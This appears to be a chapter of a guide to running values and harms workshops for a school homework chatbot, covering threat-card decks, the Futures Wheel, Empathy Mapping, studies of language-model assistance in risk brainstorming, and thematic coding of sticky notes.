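### The Security Cards

People writing in silence tend to write what is already on their minds, so it helps to give them prompts. For attackers, a ready-made set exists. Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013), in *The Security Cards*, present a deck that students, researchers and developers can use to explore threats to a particular system. The University of Washington offers it as a free PDF. Each card has a title and a photograph on one side, and questions and examples on the other. There are 42 cards in four dimensions:

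- Human Impact has eight titled cards, on emotional, financial, physical and societal well-being, personal data, relationships, the biosphere and unusual impacts.
- Adversary's Motivations has twelve, including money, politics, curiosity or boredom, malice or revenge, and protection.
- Adversary's Resources has ten, such as expertise, time, inside knowledge and impunity.
- Adversary's Methods has eight, ranging from technological and physical attacks to manipulation and the abuse of routine processes.

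The remaining four cards, one for each dimension, are blank so that groups can add their own topics.

The University of Washington's *Multi-Dimensions of Threat Discovery* sets out a classroom activity for the deck. The teacher describes a system without analyzing its security. Students form groups of three or four and read at least one card from each dimension in full. They then spend five minutes identifying direct and indirect stakeholders, and seven minutes using the Human Impact cards to work out how the system could hurt those people. For the next ten to fifteen minutes, they combine cards from at least two dimensions, at random or on purpose, and invent a threat for each combination. Each group chooses the three threats most relevant to the system. Some groups present their stakeholders, impacts and threats, and the class discusses the risks and anything that surprised them.

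The instruction sheet lists the wrong task under the heading about stakeholders. The task given there, sorting the cards by relevance, is the main task of a different activity, *Sorting by Importance* (University of Washington, 2013). Organisers should follow the heading. In *Sorting by Importance*, groups spend seven to ten minutes on each dimension, starting with Human Impact and ending with Methods. This produces a profile of the most likely attackers but takes at least half an hour.

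In both activities, the students decide what "relevant" means. It could mean that someone is likely to try the attack, that the attack is likely to work, or that it would do great damage if it worked. This ambiguity is useful in a classroom, where the point is to argue about the meaning. An organiser who wants to compare two groups' choices should fix one meaning beforehand.

The district's panel lists stakeholders and harms before it picks up the deck, so it can spend all fifteen minutes combining cards. Suppose one group draws the following four.

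| Dimension | Card | What the group makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Human Impact | Relationships | A boy has told the chatbot that he would rather live with his mother, and his father finds out |
| Adversary's Motivations | Protection | The father is in a custody dispute and believes that he is looking after his son |
| Adversary's Resources | Inside Knowledge | He knows the boy's date of birth, his teacher's name and how the school office works |
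| Adversary's Methods | Processes | He rings the office, says that his son has forgotten his password, and asks for a new one |

Together, the four cards form a complete story. The father resets the password, reads a year of chats, and quotes them to his son and perhaps to a court. No step requires technical skill. The Protection card is probably the most useful, since a group asked to picture an attacker would not easily think of a worried parent. The story also suggests specific defences, such as requiring the office to confirm a reset with the pupil in person, or keeping chats for a week instead of a year.

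Changing one card gives a different threat. With Curiosity or Boredom in place of Protection, the caller could be a classmate with a deep voice. The titled cards allow 7,680 combinations of one card from each dimension, and a group will get through perhaps five in 15 minutes. The facilitator should therefore choose some combinations in advance, so that the group considers attackers who know the victim as well as strangers.

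Neither the instruction sheets nor the short abstract in which Denning and colleagues presented the deck reports a test of whether groups find more threats with the cards than without them. The deck dates from 2013, and none of its examples involves a system that people can talk to, so a group may need a blank card for methods such as tricking a chatbot into revealing what another user told it.

### Harms without an attacker

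Three of the four dimensions describe an adversary, but most harms to values don't need one. A teacher who sets homework that assumes every pupil has the chatbot at home harms those without a computer, but has no motive for harming them that a card could describe.

Organisers can use the Human Impact cards for part of this. The opening question on the well-being and relationships cards, how the system might affect people directly or indirectly, applies whatever the cause. The next question is about harm from security failures (unavailable systems, unauthorised changes or breaches of confidentiality), which a chatbot that works perfectly does not have. Organisers can keep the opening question and replace the second with "How could this happen while the system works exactly as its makers intended?"

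They also need a replacement for the three adversary dimensions. The questions below still cover who, with what and how, as a security analyst's would, but they allow for three kinds of cause: malicious people, who want to hurt, exploit or control someone; negligent people, who could have prevented a harm with reasonable care; and well-meaning people, who are doing what they should, as far as they can tell.

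| | Malicious | Negligent | Well-meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it, and why? | Who would gain from hurting, exploiting or controlling someone through this system? | Who saves time or money by skipping a check? | Who is using or providing the system for a good reason, and what is it? |
| What makes it possible? | What access, skill or personal knowledge do they have? | Which fault is nobody's job to notice? | What don't they know, or have no time to check? |
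| How does it unfold? | What steps would they take, and what would they do if one failed? | What goes wrong on an ordinary day, and how long does it last? | What changes if they do this daily for two years, or if everybody does it? |
| Who suffers? | Whom do they target, and who else gets hurt? | Who relies on the part that fails, and who would find it hard to complain? | Who gets less benefit than others, or none, and who never chose to take part? |

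The same harm can fall into any of the three columns. A father may learn what his son told the chatbot because he tricked the school office into resetting a password, or because the vendor sends parents a weekly summary by default and nobody at the school checked the settings. Or a conscientious teacher may read the chat, worry about the boy and ring home. The boy is equally badly off in each case, but the remedies are a stricter reset procedure, a different default setting, and a rule that teachers speak to the counsellor before they speak to a parent. The district can't tell which remedy it needs from a note that reads only "father reads chats".

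The question about everybody doing it is meant to identify harms that build up across many users, such as teachers losing the ability to tell which pupils can plan an essay. The questions about who gets less or none are meant to identify harms from unequal access, which fall on people who barely appear in a description of how the system works.

Participants can also reasonably ask how often negligent and well-meant harms happen, because these harms don't involve an attacker looking for weak points. If the chatbot wrongly flags one pupil in 500 for cheating, a district with 10,000 pupils can expect about 20 false accusations. A vendor's engineer or a pilot study could provide the real rate.

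It is probably best to start with the well-meant column, as in the timetable. Participants can imagine hackers and bullies more easily than a kind teacher whose homework leaves someone out, and once the wall is full of cards about hackers, they may write more of the same.

*Design Fiction for Cybersecurity* offers some evidence that prompts drawn from outside the security field bring out harms of this kind. In this pilot study, Loureiro-Koechlin, Córdoba-Pachón and colleagues (2022) invented a health app that analyses its users' genes and can control other devices. Four security experts listed threats to it. Postgraduate students with experience of software development then discussed the app for twenty minutes, and each of three short stories about it for another twenty. In one story, the app stops a user with a health condition from buying alcohol, so the user loses autonomy even though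 there is no attacker.

The students raised forms of bias, including ageism, that the experts had not listed, but missed insider threats and insecure code, which the experts had listed. No group spent eighty minutes on the app without reading the stories, so the extra time may have helped as much as the fiction did. The students also had different training from the experts.

### The Futures Wheel

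Some organisers prefer a method that leads participants from one idea to the next. Govers and colleagues argue for this because free-form sessions suffer from blocking and fear of judgement, and because companies that assess AI risks already use structured methods. In their workshops on a chatbot companion, they report that two such methods, the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping, clearly outperformed a blank canvas. But they held only one workshop for each combination of method and AI assistance, six in all, so one lively group could account for much of the difference.

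Jerome Glenn invented the Futures Wheel as a student in 1971. In *The Futures Wheel*, Glenn (2021) describes how the facilitator writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks the group for its direct consequences, which form a ring around it. The group then adds a second ring for the consequences of those consequences, and usually a third. Bengston (2015), in a guide with the same title, recommends groups of four to six. He advises them to complete each ring before starting the next, because following a single chain to its end encourages the linear thinking that the method is meant to counter.

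For the school, the facilitator might write "Every pupil uses the chatbot for homework" in the middle. In the first ring, essays become longer and cleaner, which looks like good news. In the second, teachers come to expect such essays. In the third, a boy who shares one phone with two sisters gets lower marks for work that would have earned a good mark the year before. No attacker or software fault causes this harm, and few participants would have reached it from the question "What could go wrong?" One reason *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) gives for using the Wheel with chatbots is that the later rings take people beyond the obvious risks.

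A complete wheel takes a long time to fill in. Bengston describes one about ageing forests in the northern United States, with 5 direct consequences, 26 in the second ring and 122 in the third. At twenty seconds each, those 153 entries would take a group 51 minutes. He therefore recommends the method for relatively narrow changes. The chatbot's first two years in one district would be narrow enough, but "AI in education" would produce an unmanageable wheel.

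Users of the method disagree about which consequences belong on the wheel. Bengston accepts even very unlikely ones. Glenn describes a stricter "rule of unanimity", under which an entry goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. Govers and colleagues adopted that rule for their workshops. It keeps out idle speculation but gives each participant a veto. If only the counsellor knows how pupils behave after a teacher has reported them, seven confident colleagues can keep the best-informed entry off the wheel. For a workshop about values, it seems better to include such an entry and mark it as disputed.

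The outer rings need cautious reading. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, a third-ring consequence has a one in eight chance of occurring by that route. Glenn warns that the wheel can obscure how likely the consequences are and when they would happen, and that a group may mistake a correlation for a cause. The diagram makes this mistake easier because all its links look equally certain.

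### Empathy Mapping

Empathy Mapping, by contrast, concentrates on one person. The group draws a diagram with the stakeholder in the middle and fills in the space around them. In *Empathy Map Canvas* (Gray, 2017), the group starts with who the person is and what they need to do, moves on to what they see, say, do and hear, and finishes with what they think and feel, including their fears and hopes. Tufts University's *Empathy Map* allows one to three hours, depending on the number of stakeholders.

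Govers and colleagues adapted the method for AI by having each team map one person it found easy to relate to and one it didn't. Participants then marked each entry positive, negative or neutral, and turned the negative ones into risks. Including the second person is sensible because a panel of professionals will otherwise tend to choose someone much like themselves.

The district's panel might map a twelve-year-old who arrived from abroad last year. She sees her classmates finish in ten minutes. She hears her teacher tell the class to use their own words. She says the homework was easy, but she copies the chatbot's answer, half of which she can't read. She thinks its English will always be better than hers, and she feels ashamed to ask for help. The conflict between what she says and what she does points to a harm: her teacher believes she is coping and stops checking. A wheel might miss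 this harm because nothing in the girl's situation is a trend.

Maps like this tend to help participants identify shame, dependence and loss of confidence, all of which matter for autonomy and dignity. They are less useful for identifying harms that affect many people at once, such as a widening gap between schools. The Futures Wheel is better for those wider harms and weaker on the personal ones. An organiser with time for only one of the two exercises could check during the break which kind of harm is missing from the wall and choose the exercise that suits it.

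The bigger problem is that the adults have made the girl up. Tufts University tells groups to rely on research about the stakeholder where they can and to mark their guesses for checking. Arizona State University's *Get Started* has participants label each entry as a fact or an assumption with a coloured dot. On the district's map, nearly every dot would mark an assumption. The district can check these assumptions in the pupils' sessions, but only after the pupils have written their own notes, because a child who sees an adult's version first may just agree with it.

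## Using language models in the workshop

The adults on the district's panel had to invent the twelve-year-old on their empathy map. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can create a character like her in seconds, along with forty other people the panel hadn't considered. It can also suggest harms, look up past incidents and sort the notes on the wall.

### Roles and stages

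Govers and colleagues distinguish three roles for a model: a peer adds ideas as another participant would, a facilitator organises the ideas and keeps the group moving, and an expert supplies specialist information. If participants are discussing a pupil who tells the school chatbot about her father's drinking, a peer might suggest that a supply teacher could read what she wrote. A facilitator would group that suggestion with others about disclosure, and an expert would explain whether the school has to report what the pupil wrote.

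They also divide a session into three stages, in which participants first produce ideas, then group and refine them, and finally propose remedies. At each stage the tool can interrupt or wait for someone to ask. In the earlier studies they reviewed, models acted as peers almost entirely in the first stage. They found eight tools for assessing the impact of AI, all of which served one person working alone.

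### Farsight, an early tool for individuals

One of those eight came from researchers at Google. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. The tool reads the prompt, shows news reports about similar applications that went wrong, and uses a model to generate a tree of use cases, stakeholders and harms. The user can edit, delete or extend any branch.

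The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people at a large technology company, in three groups of 14. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a program that detects toxic text. One group used Farsight for this, another used a simpler version of it, and the third used a document that combined existing guides. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

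Farsight's users listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first (p = 0.0028), and users of the simpler version listed 3.00 more (p = 0.0003). Users with the document listed 0.14 fewer. These tests compared each group with its own earlier performance, not with the other groups.

Participants also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started from ways the software could fail, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from a person in a situation, such as a student using the summariser for an assignment. All three aids had this effect, but Farsight had the strongest, and it also did the most to make people consider indirect stakeholders and harms that lead to other harms. A facilitator can teach much of this without a model by asking about people and uses before asking about harms, as in the district's timetable.

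Seven raters, four of them authors of the study, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had produced them. Neither score changed significantly, but the raters barely agreed with one another. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy are poor evidence that quality held steady as the lists grew.

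Participants also disagreed about what counts as a harm. One possible harm generated by the model was that students without a maths-tutoring app might feel left behind. Some thought this was important, while others objected to blaming an application for harm to people who don't use it. A school district would have to settle this question before counting harms.

### An assistant for a whole team

Govers and colleagues designed their tool for groups, starting with five workshops that involved 28 people in total. In two workshops, participants worked without AI and said what help they would have liked. In the other three, they tried a first version of the tool, built into an online whiteboard, that posted its own idea every five to seven minutes. Participants found the interruptions intrusive, and one called them "patronising".

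The second version responded only when somebody asked. It could give a hint of three to five words about a neglected area, write or refine an idea, group similar notes, and find real incidents. It used GPT-4.1 for everything except the incident search, which used a small version of GPT-4o.

The researchers then evaluated this version in ten workshops with 54 people in the summer of 2025. Six were the chatbot-companion workshops, three with the tool and three without. The other four were about a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants, and used only the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping. The paper's picture captions conflict with these numbers, since they number the workshops up to twelve and assign only three to the kidney system. The table of participants supports the count of ten, because its headcounts add up to 54 only if there were four kidney workshops. Each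 comparison therefore has either three or two teams on each side.

Five raters scored every idea. They came from a pool of 90 people recruited online who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. The raters agreed well, with a Kendall's W of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for risks.

| Measure | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney, with AI | Kidney, without AI |
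|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Easy to engage with (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Unique to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, the differences in plausibility, probability, severity and engagement were significant (p < 0.001), while uniqueness and novelty hardly differed. For the kidney system, only the difference in uniqueness was significant (p < 0.01).

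The chatbot teams produced 242 risks, benefits and remedies with the tool and 163 without it, an increase of 48%. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report an increase of 22%, but that is the increase in benefits alone. Their counts for all three categories add up to 138 ideas with the tool and 98 without it, an increase of 41%. Most of the extra ideas were remedies, and raters thought the remedies produced with the tool were slightly more effective than those produced without it. However, 14 people worked on the kidney system with the tool and 11 without it, so the increase per person was about 11%, compared with 39% for the chatbot.

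These results need caution for two further reasons. First, the researchers report average scores and significance levels but no standardised effect sizes, and they mention no adjustment for ideas that came from the same team. The tests therefore show that these particular notes differed, but they are weaker evidence that the tool would help another team. Second, the researchers do not report whether the raters knew which ideas came from teams with AI. They had told the model to end its risks with a category label in brackets, so an attentive rater could have recognised the model's ideas unless someone removed the labels.

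Neither of the kidney teams that used the tool included anyone from health or life sciences, so nobody was well placed to pick out a good suggestion. This may explain the limited gains on the kidney system. GPT-4.1 is also far behind the models of late 2026, and a current model might do much better on a specialised system.

The chatbot teams with AI finished less anxious than those without it (1.77 against 2.47 out of five) and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count both as improvements. A district deciding whether to buy a chatbot has less reason to welcome them, because making assessors feel better about a chatbot does not make it safer.

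Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the model. The researchers noticed that the model's ideas were mostly about weaknesses in the AI itself, while people wrote more about effects on society and effects over time. Teams turned to the model mainly when they were stuck or running out of time. One participant admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

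Govers and colleagues conclude that at the start, while people are producing ideas, a model should only give hints when they ask or get stuck, and check facts on request. Later, it can group notes, find duplicates and point out missing themes. When the team discusses remedies, it can propose complete solutions. No workshop compared early and late help with everything else equal, so this advice rests on what participants said and did. It fits the older finding that people gain from others' ideas after they have written down their own.

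The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* draws on the views of 167 professionals in 55 countries who study possible futures. They valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive work, and many doubted the quality of what it wrote.

### Simulated stakeholders

Organisers can also use a model before the workshop. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) have a model play dozens of stakeholders and give the resulting list of risks to a human workshop as a starting point. They warn organisers not to submit such a list to regulators in place of evidence from real people. They do not name the model they used.

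The process can start with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end-users and regulators. The researchers' software has the model play each role and asks who else the AI system affects or who can influence it. A regulator might name a child-protection charity, and the charity might name foster parents. Social researchers use the same method, called snowballing, to find interviewees through other interviewees. The software merges roles that mean nearly the same thing and repeats the question until no new ones appear or it reaches a set limit.

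Each answer becomes a link from the stakeholder who gave it to the stakeholder it names. The software removes weak links and loops so that ideas travel in one direction. In each round, a simulated stakeholder reads the risks from those who link to it and then writes its own. A small-world network, which has tight clusters of related roles and a few links between the clusters, worked best.

The software then ranks the risks by who raised them. One way to do this is to use betweenness centrality, which measures how often a stakeholder lies on the shortest route between two others. For stakeholder *v*, it is the sum of σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t) over all pairs of other stakeholders *s* and *t*. Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, and σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through *v*. A risk's score is the sum of the betweenness centralities of the stakeholders who raised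 it.

Suppose the school chatbot has five stakeholders. The developer names the security engineer and the head teacher. The security engineer also names the head teacher. The head teacher names a parent, and the parent names the pupil's brother. Neither the developer nor the security engineer has a direct link to the parent or the brother, and the head teacher has no direct link to the brother. That makes five unlinked pairs, each with one shortest route. Four of these routes pass through the head teacher and three through the parent.

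| Stakeholder | Number of links | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 | 0 |
| Security engineer | 2 | 0 |
| Head teacher | 3 | 4 |
| Parent | 2 | 3 |
| Brother | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that the developer and the security engineer both raise the theft of chat records, while only the parent worries that the pupil is telling the chatbot her brother's secrets. If the software ranks risks by number of links, theft comes first, by 4 to 2. If it uses betweenness, the brother's secrets come first, by 3 to 0. In this way, betweenness promotes concerns that the technical staff don't share. But it favours people who connect others, and they are not always the people with the most to lose. The brother's own score is zero, so a risk that only he raised would come last.

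### How well the simulation did

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of their system using 244 risks that 45 practitioners had listed for a chatbot companion. Five AI ethicists, recruited online, rated the risks. The combined score below is the average of the scores for plausibility, likelihood, uniqueness, usability and severity. All scores are out of five.

| Method | Combined score | Novelty |
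|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Simulated stakeholders without a designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Random network, snowballed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, snowballed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |

Finding more stakeholders through snowballing raised novelty much more than changing the shape of the network did, although the researchers stress the network. With a small-world network, snowballing raised novelty from 2.36 to 3.48. With snowballed roles, replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it from 3.22 to 3.48. The researchers report no significance tests for these differences.

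The scoring method is a more serious problem. The researchers matched the risks that the systems produced to the practitioners' risks and based the scores on the 108 practitioner risks that had a match. The other 136, more than half, matched nothing that the systems produced. A risk that no practitioner had thought of could not score, so the scores don't measure how well the systems find risks that people miss.

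Even the novelty ratings are hard to interpret. Raters gave the top mark for novelty to a simulated parent's concern that users would rely too much on the chatbot and neglect real relationships, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this risk is already in the literature. They don't report whether the raters knew where the risks came from.

The human benchmark may include risks written by a model. Zhou and colleagues took it from the workshops by Govers and colleagues and describe those sessions as starting from a blank slate. They count eight workshops, but their total of 45 people (15 men and 30 women) matches nine of the chatbot workshops that Govers and colleagues list, six of which had an AI tool. If these are the same sessions, a model wrote some of the risks attributed to practitioners.

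The second test is more useful because it had people work from the lists. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams read a report containing risks from the practitioners, and the other six read one with the same number of risks from the simulation. All the teams then filled in a Futures Wheel about a chatbot companion.

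| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the simulated list named more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 versus 2.4) and more harms from the way people interact with the chatbot (8.2 versus 6.0). Teams with the practitioners' list named slightly more privacy and security risks. Zhou and colleagues call some of these differences significant but give no p-values, and with only 11 teams, a couple of talkative groups could strongly affect the results. They also counted and classified the risks but had no one rate them.

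The two lists differed in style as well as origin. The practitioners' list included fragments such as "Possibilities of scams", while most of the simulated risks were full sentences about what might happen to someone. It is easier to ask "what happens next?" about a sentence like that than about a fragment. The researchers could have rewritten both lists in the same style to find out whether the simulation or the wording helped.

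In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had simulated participants complete the Futures Wheel exercise for four products, ranging from a chatbot companion to an imaginary app for arranging one's death. The simulation produced 103 risks. They also ran sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, who could ask for AI suggestions in one version of the exercise. The experts named fewer risks than the simulation produced, and the risks they named were less systemic but more likely. Laypeople raised more emotional concerns.

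The researchers filtered the simulated output to keep systemic risks, which explains part of the contrast. Separate groups of specialists also rated the two sets, 170 for the simulated risks and 120 for the human ones, so some of the difference in scores could come from the raters. Still, it seems sensible to divide the work as the study proposes, with the model widening the search and people judging which risks are likely and what living with them would be like.

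Other designs leave people out altogether. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) describes a panel of five to eight simulated specialists under a simulated facilitator. Each specialist consists of one program that proposes ideas and another that criticises them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants considered using simulated experts to supplement or replace scarce human ones. But they were discussing how to estimate risks, and a model that estimates known risks well may still fail to identify new ones.

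### Familiar risks and similar lists

The main objection to using language models for ideas is that they return risks everybody already knows. A related worry is that groups using the same models will produce similar lists. This can happen even when the models return less familiar risks, because every group may get the same ones.

Research on other creative tasks gives some support to the worry about similarity. In *IDEAFix* (2026), careful prompting made individual ideas more novel, but different models still produced similar ideas, many of them about digital technology. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared people with three models on tasks involving metaphors. The most diverse model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the human answers. The models came closer to human diversity only when their writing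 became less fluent.

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because their metaphors about time fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues think the case has been overstated. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), they repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but there were also many rare comparisons, such as to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Different prompts reliably made the answers more diverse. They also noted that the original study had collected no human answers for comparison. Models therefore do tend to repeat one idea, at least on this topic, but an organiser can get more varied answers by changing the prompt.

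The risk studies also suggest that the kind of risk a model produces depends on the question it is given. In the tool by Govers and colleagues, the model mostly produced weaknesses of the AI, but the prompts had asked for one specific risk in under ten words. Fröhling and colleagues asked simulated participants to work through the rings of a Futures Wheel and obtained many effects on society. Neither study shows that models can produce only one kind of risk.

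The workshop results provide much less evidence about whether AI makes teams' lists more alike. Govers and colleagues found that AI left the average novelty of chatbot risks unchanged, and Zhou and colleagues found that their list led to more risks per team, but neither result measures similarity between teams. A single school district can ignore this question, but it matters to a regulator who reads a hundred companies' assessments, because a harm that a popular model overlooks could be missing from most of them.

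No published risk workshop seems to have used the models of late 2026 yet. Better models may well produce better lists of risks, but companies that all adopt the same model could still end up with similar lists.

### Adding a model to the school's session

For the district's two-hour session, a cautious organiser could use a model at four points.

| When | What the model does | What people do with it |
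|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Snowballs from the users, teachers and parents to other stakeholders | Look for missing people and invite some of them |
| The day before | Writes its own list of harms | Put the list away unread |
| During the break | Groups similar notes | Check the groups and keep every original note |
| Just before the last round of writing | Gives five short hints about gaps and looks up related incidents | Check that the incidents are real, then write in response |

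The organisers should not use the model during the silent writing, when participants are most likely to come up with their own ideas. They should mark any note it generates later, as they do with an author's notes. They should also record the model's name and version and the exact prompts, because nobody can repeat the exercise without them.

The pupils' sessions are better without a model. Children may write about trouble at home, and there is little reason to send their notes to another company.

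After the session, the organisers can open the model's list and compare it with the notes on the wall. If the model listed a serious harm that nobody wrote down, the panel can discuss it at a short follow-up meeting. If the counsellor or the nineteen-year-old wrote something that isn't on the model's list, the district learns what it would have missed by asking only the model.

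## Coding the responses into stakeholders, uses, harms and values

The district's session could easily leave two hundred notes on the wall, more than the official who decides on the contract will read. The organisers condense them by thematic coding, which means labelling each note with short descriptions, called codes, and then grouping the codes into themes. The coders make dozens of small decisions in the process, and readers will know about hardly any of them unless the coders write them down.

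### From ten notes to three themes

Suppose the wall includes these ten notes:

1. Boy asks the chatbot if he is gay, and the weekly summary goes to his parents
2. Supply teacher reads what a girl wrote about her father's drinking
3. Pupils new to English copy answers they can't read, and a teacher accuses them of cheating
4. Classmate guesses a password and posts the chats
5. Girl can only use it when her mother's phone is free
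6. Every essay comes out with the same five paragraphs
7. Boy talks to it every night instead of to his friends
8. Girl practises an apology to a friend
9. Cheating
10. Vendor doubles the price once teachers depend on it

The coders type up each note word for word, with its writer's number. A workable rule is to split a note only if each part would describe a harm by itself. Note 3 describes two harms with different remedies, so it becomes 3a (copying) and 3b (the accusation). Note 1 also has two halves, but neither means much without the other, so it stays whole.

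Next, the coders label who is affected, what the person is using the chatbot for and what goes wrong. At this stage the labels should stay close to the writer's words.

| Note | Who is affected | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pupil | Asking a personal question | Parents learn a secret |
| 2 | Pupil, her father | Confiding about home | Teacher learns a family secret |
| 3a | Pupils new to English | Getting answers | They learn nothing from the homework |
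| 3b | Pupils new to English | Getting answers | Teacher accuses them of cheating |
| 4 | Pupil | Not stated | Classmates read private chats |
| 5 | Pupil without her own device | Not stated | She has less access than her classmates |
| 6 | Pupils | Writing essays | Essays become alike |
| 7 | Pupil, his friends | Company | He loses touch with his friends |
| 8 | Pupil, her friend | Rehearsing a conversation | None |
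| 9 | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| 10 | School district | Not stated | Costs rise and leaving is hard |

Coders should not fill gaps with guesses. Note 9 could be about pupils who cheat or pupils whom a teacher wrongly suspects of cheating. The organisers can ask the writer what they meant, and if that fails, the note stays unclear. Note 8 describes no harm, but it still belongs in the list of uses.

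The coders then merge labels that mean nearly the same thing. Notes 1, 2 and 4 can share the code "unwanted reader", which the codebook might define as "someone the pupil did not choose to tell learns what the pupil wrote". The codebook also needs an example, such as note 2, and a borderline case that the code excludes, such as a vendor that trains a model on the chats without anyone reading them. The remedy depends on who the reader is, so the coders should keep the original labels alongside the merged one. Merging notes more readily will also change any later estimate of how many harms the workshop missed.

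Grouping codes into themes takes more judgement. In *One size fits all?*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke define a theme as a pattern of shared meaning with a central idea, and distinguish it from a topic. "Privacy" is only a topic, whereas "Pupils can't tell who will read what they confide" is a theme that someone could dispute.

A second theme might be that the chatbot takes over practice that pupils need. It covers notes 3a, 6 and 7, because in each a pupil stops practising something, whether writing or keeping friends. Note 8 is evidence against this theme, because the girl gets extra practice at a difficult conversation. The coders should report note 8 next to the others and perhaps limit the theme to pupils who let the chatbot do the work for them. A third theme, that pupils with the least help at home gain the least, covers notes 3b and 5 and also 3a, since a note can belong to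 two themes.

Finally, the coders look for notes that don't fit any theme, such as note 10. It is better to list this note separately than to stretch the third theme to cover it or put it under "other", where it would be overlooked. The coders then reread the wall for similar notes. Even if they find none, note 10 should appear in the results, since its writer may be the only participant who knows how hard it is to move pupils' records to another vendor.

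### Separating the harm from the value

The table has no column for values because the coders should add it last. Someone could in principle check whether a harm happened, such as whether a summary reached a boy's parents, but the coder often supplies the value at stake, as happened in the Washington workshop.

Note 1 shows why the two need separate columns. One coder may assign it to privacy, because the parents learned something that the boy had kept from them. Another may assign it to autonomy, because he should have been the one to decide whether and when to tell them. Both are right, but privacy is a reason to send less information to fewer people, while autonomy is a reason to ask the boy before sending anything.

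Coders may assign two values to one note and should write a short reason for each. If they could assign only one, the totals would be tidier, but they would have to discard a value they had good reason to record. When a participant writes only "privacy!" on a note, coders should record the value and leave the harm blank, rather than add a harm the participant didn't mention, such as a data breach.

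### A ready-made list or codes from the notes

Coders can take the categories for values from an existing list or work them out from the notes. Cheong and colleagues' paper includes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten universal values, among them benevolence, self-direction and security. It also cites a survey by Schwartz and Bardi, which found that people in 63 societies widely agree that benevolence and self-direction matter most. But Cheong and colleagues sorted their own results into five other groups.

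An existing list of values makes workshops easier to compare. It also helps coders notice values that the notes don't mention, which they can't do with codes drawn only from the notes. Tradition, for example, is another of Schwartz's ten values, and none of the notes above mentions it. A coder who sees the empty row may realise that nobody asked how religious families would feel about the chatbot's answers on sex or evolution.

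Coders working from a list can also easily miss or blur whatever it doesn't name. None of Schwartz's ten values is called privacy, so notes 1, 2 and 4 would probably end up under self-direction or security, and a reader looking for privacy wouldn't find them. Coders might leave out note 10 altogether. A list based on a survey of what people care about most may also omit things a new technology could damage.

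Braun and Clarke describe the choice between drawing codes from the notes and starting from a list as a continuum, because nobody reads notes without assumptions. A lawyer, for example, will notice legal duties whether or not they are on a list. For a values workshop, it seems best to draw codes from the notes first and then use a published list to check whether any note describes a threat to each value. Coders who read the list first will probably look for the values they have just read, such as privacy, autonomy and fairness, and stop looking once they find them.

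### Two rounds of coding in the social touch workshops

The Washington paper describes its coding in one sentence. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe their coding more fully in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*. They studied devices that record a touch and reproduce it elsewhere, so a person could, for example, send a hug to a partner abroad. They held three workshops with 24 people: six potential users, six professionals from fields such as law, psychology and dance, and twelve researchers who work on touch technology. Groups started from a "what if" question, such as what would happen if people could replay the touch of someone who had died. They then mapped the consequences in rings, much as on a Futures Wheel, and produced five maps.

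The researchers coded the sticky notes and used recordings of the discussion for context and quotations. In the first round, descriptive coding, they summarised each consequence in a word or short phrase. In the second, focused coding, they looked for patterns among those summaries. Two researchers coded all five maps, and two more joined them for the maps from the third workshop. They worked individually, then met to compare codes and group them into possible themes. The whole team checked whether the notes and transcripts supported each theme and whether the themes together covered the range of what participants had imagined.

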